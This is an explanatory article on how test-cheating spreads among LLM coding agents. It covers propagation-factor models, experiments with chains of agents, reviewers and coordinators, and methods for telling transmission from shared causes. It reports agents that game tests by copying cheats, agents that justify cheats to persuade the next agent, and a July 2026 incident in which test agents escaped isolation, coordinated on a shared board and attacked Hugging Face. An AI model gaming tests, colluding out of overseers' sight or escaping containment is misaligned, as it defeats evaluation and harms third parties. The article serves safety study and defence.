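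GPT-5.5 hardly ever cheated on its first attempt, but it later cheated on 29% of the problems it had initially failed. Testing only first submissions would therefore miss most of its copying. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because agents have more chances in the second, which also excludes every problem where an immediate cheat passed. That exclusion may be why the figures for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are lower in the second column.

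Repeated failure alone probably doesn't explain the increase. In a related experiment, coders followed plans from a model that had not learned to cheat. They had up to 16 attempts at each problem and got test results after each failure, but they cheated on at most 1% of problems. That experiment did not include GPT-5.5 as a coder.

A low copying rate can mean that a model won't cheat, or that it can't work out how. With ten of the Qwen source's solutions to copy, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cheated on fewer than 1% of the problems it had first failed. When the same source wrote plans for it in plain language and revised them after each failure, it cheated on 37% of problems. The model was evidently willing to cheat when another agent explained how, though it may also have treated the plan as an instruction. GPT-5.5's low first-attempt rate needs another explanation, because it wrote the cheat in later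 attempts.

The planning experiment also shows that cheating learned in one role can carry over to another. The sources had learned to cheat only as coders, yet about 72% of the Qwen source's plans contained instructions for the coder to cheat. With revised plans, the closed models cheated on 2% (Claude Opus 5) to 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of problems.

Cheats also spread through a shared memory that recorded every past submission and its test result. With the Gemini source from the table, 61% of Qwen3-235B's submissions were cheats, compared with 39% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.3% for GPT-5.5.

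### The propagation factor

Whether a cheat spreads beyond the first copy depends on how much honest work agents see alongside it. Suppose a share x of the passing solutions in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees k passing solutions drawn at random. If x is small, an agent sees one cheat with probability about kx and rarely sees two. If an agent that has seen a cheat then cheats successfully with probability θ, successful cheats make up a share of about kxθ of all attempts.

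Let u be the chance that an attempt passes when the agent has seen no cheats. Only passing solutions reach the next agent, so cheats make up about kxθ/u of what that agent can see. Each step therefore multiplies the share of cheats by the propagation factor

R = kθ/u

A rare cheat becomes more common if R is above 1 and less common if R is below 1. The reproduction number of a simple contagion has the same threshold, but R also depends on u because honest solutions compete with cheats for a place among the examples. Agents that solve more problems honestly therefore spread the cheat less.

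Suppose agents see five examples and have an 8% chance of cheating after seeing one cheat. If they pass half the time without cheating, R is 5 × 0.08/0.5, or 0.8. A rare cheat would then die out, falling from 1% of passing solutions to about 0.3% after five steps. If the tasks are harder and the agents pass only 20% of the time without cheating, R is 2. The cheat's share would then double at each step, at least initially, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

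### Where the approximation ends

Doubling can't continue for long, because agents soon see several cheats at once. If a second or third cheat has no further effect on them and their honest success rate stays at 20%, cheats reach about 14% of passing solutions after five steps, instead of the 32% that doubling would give, and level off at about 22%. If each cheat instead has an independent 8% chance of converting an agent, they level off at about 46%. R measures only the initial growth, so it is the same in both cases.

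These percentages are shares of passing solutions, and most attempts at hard tasks fail. When 22% of passing solutions are cheats, only about 6% of all attempts are successful cheats. An evaluator that shares only passing solutions therefore makes a fairly uncommon behaviour look common to the next agent.

An R below 1 doesn't guarantee safety if cheats are already common. Suppose each agent sees five examples, and cheats 2% of the time if one or two of them are cheats but 90% of the time if three or more are. In the second case, its chance of passing honestly also drops from 50% to 10%. R is then 0.2, so rare cheats disappear quickly. But if cheats make up more than about 34% of passing solutions, they become more common with every step. This is a complex contagion with a tipping point, which a test with a single cheat would not reveal.

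The formula also assumes that agents never cheat without an example. If they did so on one attempt in a thousand, the share in the easier case above would settle just under 1% instead of falling to zero. Vaid's agents cheated far more often than that without examples, so for them an R below 1 would limit copying but not end cheating.

Chance can end a chain even when R is above 1, just as it can eliminate the seed of a simple contagion. If each attempt at the next step has a 2% chance of being a successful cheat, there is about a 36% chance that 50 attempts will include no successful cheats. With 163 attempts, one for each test problem in these experiments, that chance falls to about 4%. Hu and colleagues proved that if each agent makes enough attempts and the conditions for growth hold throughout, cheats will very probably reach a given level and stay above it for many steps.

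The most questionable assumption is that agents keep responding to a cheat in the same way. This would require each copy to be as persuasive as the original, but in the longest-lasting chains the copies became more persuasive.

### Six steps away from the source

In each chain, six agents running on the same model worked one after another. The first saw solutions from a trained source, and each later agent saw only solutions by the agent before it. Hu and colleagues ran the chains on all 163 problems, and again on hard problems that the model had solved in at most four of eight attempts.

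The values of θ and u were measured separately for two models so that the chains could be compared with the formula. Each agent tried every problem eight times with one cheat among five examples and eight times with five honest examples. No agent cheated when all its examples were honest.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the estimated R was below 1 on both sets of problems, and the cheat faded in both. The same was true for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set. On the hard problems, the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on the comments in the code. R was below 1 when the cheat came without a justification, but 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when a comment defended it. This means that an agent that had seen one justified cheat was about two-thirds as likely to cheat successfully as an agent that had seen none was to pass.

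In the hard-problem chains, the share of cheats rose sharply between the second and third steps and then stayed high. Justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, according to ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the comments. The Gemma source had usually submitted little more than the trick, but later agents placed it inside otherwise normal code and gave reasons for it. By the sixth step, Gemini's solutions led most other models to copy the cheat more often than the original source's solutions had.

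This suggests how a cheat that would otherwise die out can survive. Bare cheats have an R below 1, so they become rarer at each step. But if an agent adds a good excuse to one before they all disappear, that version can spread. Cheats with persuasive comments may also be copied more often, which would make such comments more common without any agent trying to persuade the next one. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether this selection occurs or whether each agent just elaborates on what it sees.

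The comparison between justified and unjustified cheats also doesn't isolate the effect of the comment, because the cheats were taken from the chains as they were, and those with comments may have differed in other ways. The researchers separated the two kinds after seeing justifications appear in the chains, so R = 3.4 helps explain the growth but was not a prediction of it. It is also the only estimate above 1 in this comparison, and it applies to one of two models and only on hard problems.

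### Adding honest solutions

Hard tasks may change θ as well as u, since an agent that can't solve a problem may be more tempted to cheat. The chains alone therefore can't show that honest solutions hold a cheat back. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding correct solutions to the pool from which the next agent's examples came. If a share s of the candidates are supplied solutions that always pass, the factor becomes

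R = (1 − s)kθ / ((1 − s)u + s)

In the earlier hard-task example, where R was 2, one in every six candidates would have to be a supplied solution to bring R down to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and the well-justified cheats from the end of a chain, the researchers calculated that 53% of candidates would have to be supplied solutions.

The researchers then ran chains in which they supplied honest solutions as 0%, 36%, 53% or 69% of the candidates. Cheating grew at 0%, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third step. This is the best evidence for the formula, because all the chains started from the same first-step solutions and differed only in how much honest work the researchers added. It also suggests that adding honest solutions can reduce cheating without anyone having to identify the cheats, although cheating declined only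 in the chains where more than half of the candidates came from outside.

An agent combining several solutions was also less likely to deliver a cheat when an honest solution had passed. Hu and colleagues gave various models four solutions to the same problem, one from a cheating source and three from ordinary coders, and told them which had passed. When only the cheat had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 43% of cases with the Gemma source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35% with the Qwen source, while several other models never did. When an honest coder's solution had also passed, no model delivered a cheat in more than 1% of cases.

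### When a reviewer stops the growth

A reviewer that checks passing solutions before other agents see them changes the mix in a similar way. If it accepts a share h of the cheats and a share n of the other passing solutions, the propagation factor is multiplied by h/n. Rare cheats decline if

h/n < 1/R

To stop a cheat from spreading, the reviewer has to accept cheats less than half as often as honest solutions when R is 2, and less than 29% as often when R is 3.4. Being equally stricter with all solutions doesn't help, because it removes honest examples as fast as cheats. For example, a reviewer that rejects half of everything leaves R unchanged. If R is 3.4 and the reviewer accepts 20% of cheats, it must accept at least 68% of honest solutions to stop the cheat from spreading.

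The condition assumes that agents can't see rejected cheats, but in Vaid's study these cheats stayed in the record and other agents still copied them. The condition also assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of cheats throughout. That share may fall if comments that persuade the next coder also persuade the reviewer.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, reviewers blocked most cheats before delivery, but most reviewers accepted more cheats when a line in the prompt stated that all tests had passed. The same information made agents more willing to copy a cheat in Vaid's experiments. When reviewers could see that line, they generally accepted cheats from closed models more often than cheats from open ones.

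The researchers also let reviewers send rejected solutions back for revision, up to four times per problem. Thirteen models served as both coders and reviewers, working from the Qwen source's plans. Every reviewer reduced the number of cheats delivered, and several let through none or almost none.

Asking coders to check their own work was less effective. Before each submission, a prompt asked the coder whether its code really solved the problem or only got past the tests, and told it to rewrite the code if necessary. Every model cheated less often, but most still cheated sometimes. Another test suggests one reason. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could identify the tricks as cheating in someone else's code, but when asked about using one itself, it sometimes described the trick as a safeguard against cheating. It did this more often after reward training.

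### The cost in honest solutions

Even the reviewers that caught almost every cheat rejected some solutions that Hu and colleagues had confirmed as genuine. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested how well six recent models reviewed short Python and Java programs for ordinary programming errors. After correcting mislabelled programs, Farrag found that the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way.

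If reviewers recognised cheats as reliably as these errors, they would accept cheats only about 1% as often as honest work, far too rarely for cheats to spread even when R is 3.4. But a deliberate cheat can come with comments meant to justify it, and competition problems are harder to check than short exercises. Reviewers' mistakes can also be hard for a coder to correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists reasons models give for rejecting correct code, including requirements nobody stated, imagined runtime errors and complaints about speed when the task set no limit.

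A reviewer can stop cheats from spreading without keeping every one out of the finished work. If R is 2, a reviewer that accepts 40% of cheats and 98% of honest solutions lowers it to about 0.8. Cheats would then die out among the agents, and little honest work would be lost. Until they died out, 40% of the cheats reviewed would still get past the reviewer. A designer could therefore use a lenient reviewer for shared examples and a stricter check on what goes to users, ideally with tests that don't have the flaw the cheats exploit.

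### Giving the cheater more work

So far every agent has had the same number of tasks. In many systems, though, a coordinating model assigns each task, and a cheating agent's record of passed tests can look excellent. Hu and colleagues let a coordinating model choose between a cheating source and three ordinary coders, based on their past submissions, pass rates, size and cost. The coordinator had to get as many tasks as possible solved correctly at low cost. In the control runs, an ordinary version of the source's model replaced the cheating source under the same name.

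Several coordinators chose the cheating source more often than its honest counterpart. Some still did when the researchers removed the information about size and cost, so low cost didn't fully explain the preference. The coordinators could read the earlier submissions, including the cheats, but they could favour the agent that used the cheat without adopting it themselves.

This preference can increase copying even if no agent becomes more willing to cheat. Suppose the source passes 90% of hard tasks by cheating, while three honest coders pass 20% each. If all four get the same number of tasks, 60% of the passing solutions are cheats. If the coordinator gives the source half of the tasks, that share rises to about 82%, so the next agent sees a smaller proportion of honest examples. Hu and colleagues studied routing and copying in separate experiments, so they didn't measure how much the two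 reinforce each other.

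## Telling transmission from a shared cause

Hu and colleagues could trace cheats to a source because they built the chains of agents themselves and ran controls. Outside such experiments, agents that come to behave alike may have influenced one another, but they may also share a model, prompt, task or launch time. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) quotes Max Weber's example of people on a street putting up their umbrellas when a shower starts. Each person is responding to the rain, so taking away one umbrella wouldn't lead the others to close theirs.

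### What an adoption curve leaves open

Adoption of a behaviour can follow an S-shaped curve when learners discover it independently, or when they face a common pressure that they resist to different degrees. Suppose a thousand agents face tasks they can't solve, and each starts cheating after a certain number of failures. If that number is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about one agent has started cheating by the 20th failure, 23 by the 30th, 159 by the 40th and 500 by the 50th. The curve looks like contagion, although no agent has seen another's work. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe the same effect for a product whose price falls steadily while buyers differ in what they will pay.

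Their main case is the antibiotic tetracycline, which doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe in the 1950s. A well-known study of 125 doctors there had attributed its adoption to influence among colleagues. But Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for about two mailings a week to every physician in the United States. Of the doctors who adopted it, 57% credited sales representatives with the original influence and only 7% credited colleagues. When Van den Bulte and Lilien controlled for marketing, the effect of colleagues disappeared. A later reanalysis, about half a century after the drug's introduction, disputes this and finds that doctors' social networks did contribute.

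### Why network data may not settle it

Records of who was in contact with whom often cannot show whether a behaviour passed between agents. A behaviour that did should turn up among the contacts of earlier adopters, but so can one with a shared cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey. Joey's example may have inspired him. But the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it may have made both of them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Holding Joey back would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influenced him.

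Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes it from environmental confounding, in which connected people also share surroundings that affect them. Shared surroundings probably matter more for software agents, because an operator who puts agents in contact often gives them the same model, prompt and tasks.

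Suppose half the agents have a faulty task, on which 40% cheat in any round, and half have a sound one, on which 5% do. Each agent has one contact, who has the same kind of task, and no agent influences another. An agent whose contact cheated in the last round then cheats 36% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. This difference vanishes when investigators compare only agents with the same kind of task, but if they don't know which agents have the faulty task, the difference looks like copying.

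Shalizi and Thomas proved that the problem is general. Suppose a hidden trait affects both how agents behave and which agents are in contact. An agent's past behaviour is then evidence about its own trait, and therefore about the traits of its contacts, which affect what those contacts do next. The behaviour of agents in contact is therefore correlated even if neither influences the other. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on behaviour and contacts alone can distinguish influence from the effect of the hidden trait.

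Investigators can avoid the problem by measuring either all the shared traits that affect behaviour or all those that affect contact. Operators of software agents are better placed to do this than social scientists because they know each agent's model, prompt and task, though they may not know how strongly a given task encourages the behaviour in a given model. They can also measure how alike agents become when they share a model and task but cannot contact each other.

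Checking the direction of influence doesn't solve the problem either. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so some researchers had treated a stronger estimated effect in that direction as evidence of contagion. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who didn't influence each other. In about 77% of them, the estimated effect was still stronger in the direction that contagion would predict.

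Copying can also be mistaken for a shared cause. In another simulation, people started with random choices and then copied their neighbours, who tended to share a certain trait with them. After a while the trait predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them. An operator who finds that agents running on one model cheat more than others could likewise mistake copying within that group for a property of the model.

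### Do evaluators pass on their preferences?

In June 2026, Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure how language model agents pass on preferences when they judge each other's work. In each round, an agent writes two answers using strategies drawn from a list of five, such as working step by step or relying on evidence. Another agent picks the better answer. The weight of the winning strategy then rises by 8% and that of the losing one falls by 4%, so the agent uses the winning strategy more often. After 20 rounds, Liu calculates a contagion coefficient from the agent's list of weights, w:

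γ = ‖w after − w before‖ / ‖w before‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu first tested three copies of a DeepSeek model, prompted to prefer structured answers, evidence-based answers or neither. The average coefficients for the six pairings ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

This formula measures only how far the weights moved, so a move away from the evaluator's preference counts as much as a move towards it. Chance also moves the weights, and 20 rounds of coin flips starting from equal weights would give a coefficient of roughly 0.15. Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, but the paper gives two different results. One is an average of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real evaluators. The other is 0.169, compared with 0.149 for evaluators from three different models. Neither difference is statistically significant.

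A further control removed the preferences from the prompts and gave GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same neutral instructions to judge correctness, clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The average coefficient was 0.247, compared with 0.151 when the prompts differed. If the prompted preferences had been spreading, removing them should have lowered the coefficient. Liu concludes that tendencies the models already share matter more than the prompts. Earlier, the DeepSeek agent with the neutral prompt had come to favour evidence-based answers just by judging its own work. Evaluators that share a preference would push every agent towards the same strategies, even if no evaluator had acquired it from another.

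But Liu ran this control only once, and because the coefficient ignores direction, a higher value doesn't show that the agents became more alike. The result is a good reason to suspect a shared cause, but it doesn't measure one.

The study's evidence for cascades is weaker still. Liu arranges the coefficients in a table and predicts a cascade if its largest eigenvalue is above 1, much as Wu and colleagues did with their next-generation matrix. But Liu also enters a 1 for each agent's effect on itself. If three agents affect each other with coefficients of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4, and even the coin flips gave 1.19. Without those entries, the results are 0.39 for the copies of one model and 0.30 for the three different models, far below 1. Liu acknowledges that the criterion is met almost automatically and recommends leaving the entries out in future.

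All of these experiments used three agents and at most four runs per condition. The second step of transmission also remains doubtful. The update rule changes how an agent writes, but the agent can pass a preference on only if that preference changes how it judges others. In one chain, an evaluator whose weights had already shifted moved the next agent by 0.113, compared with an average of 0.211 for the same pairing without the earlier shift.

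### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many exchanged messages on a shared board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs which agents took part and when.

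Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, which means the number had doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed sharply, and after six hours 76 agents had posted, compared with the roughly 2,800 expected at the earlier rate. Many more agents joined as new batches started on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, five days after the board appeared, about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

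Anyone who fitted a contagion model to these totals would mistake arrivals for transmission. They would also mistake departures for recovery, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process ended them. The totals also don't show how readily agents joined, because METR's graphs include only agents that used the board at some point, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

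The agents also faced a common pressure, since many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they were more persistent or had more time to find the board.

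About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, this model had learned during training to contact other agents through improvised channels. Another board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about it. So agents with the same training came up with the same idea separately. Whether an agent was on the board therefore depended on tendencies and pressures that could also lead it to cheat alone, which is the situation Shalizi and Thomas warn about.

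The agents' messages and written reasoning are still strong evidence of transmission. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent announced a breakthrough and another confirmed it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents' most common reason for joining was curiosity about how the test was scored. Agents learned of the attack from the messages, and their shared situation made it attractive. There may be no correct way to divide the participation between these two causes, since there might have been hardly any if either had been missing.

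A message on a shared board can reach hundreds of agents at once, whereas most contagion models assume that agents meet in pairs. Agents that start days later can still read the message after its writer has stopped. If 500 agents read it and 20% act on it, 100 agents adopt the behaviour in a single step, without the repeated doubling of pairwise contagion. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) finds that the format of a meeting, and not only the number of pairwise contacts, affects how language models influence each other.

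### Designs that separate the causes

Randomising which agents see a behaviour helps to tell transmission from a shared cause, because exposure then doesn't depend on an agent's task or temperament. Vaid's planted cheats are one example, and the committed minorities in the dispute over data leakage provided similar evidence.

In a comparison between exposed and unexposed agents, both groups need the same model, prompt, task and launch time. Ideally, the unexposed agents also receive a neutral message in place of the one that shows the behaviour. Liu's coin flips are a neutral control for evaluators because they remove the preference but keep the learning rule.

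Exposed agents may influence unexposed ones, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers can prevent this by keeping whole populations apart. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built 17 isolated populations for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all. One after another, the agents saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four to read and decided which of those to recommend. In one population per model, agents did not see others' choices. In the other 16, they saw how many times earlier agents in their population had recommended each song, and in half of these the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

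All populations of a given model had the same songs and the same procedure, so a shared cause would have pushed them towards the same favourites. When Hashemi and colleagues split the unexposed population into random halves, the halves had almost identical favourites, but the exposed twins drifted apart with every model. Where the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to unexposed agents did, again with every model. The twins' early differences arose only by chance, so later agents must have picked them up and amplified them.

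Transmission can still have occurred in twin populations that end up alike, as it did in the Llama-3 populations that all settled on the letter M. To detect influence that always pushes in the same direction, researchers also have to compare exposed populations with unexposed agents. Hashemi and colleagues made this comparison and found a significant difference for every model. Another check is to use different models in one population. Minegishi and colleagues gave each model its own label at the start, so a preference that the models already shared can't explain why they later agreed.

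After an incident, investigators often have only logs. These are most useful if they record when each agent started, what task it had, when it first read each message and when it first showed the behaviour. Investigators can then compare agents that have spent equally long on the same task but differ in whether they have read a message yet. METR had to reconstruct most of these times and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Even exact times wouldn't be enough if the agents that struggled most were also the first to look for messages. In the channels they provide, operators could address this by delaying each message by a different random time for each agent, so that chance decides which agents read it first.
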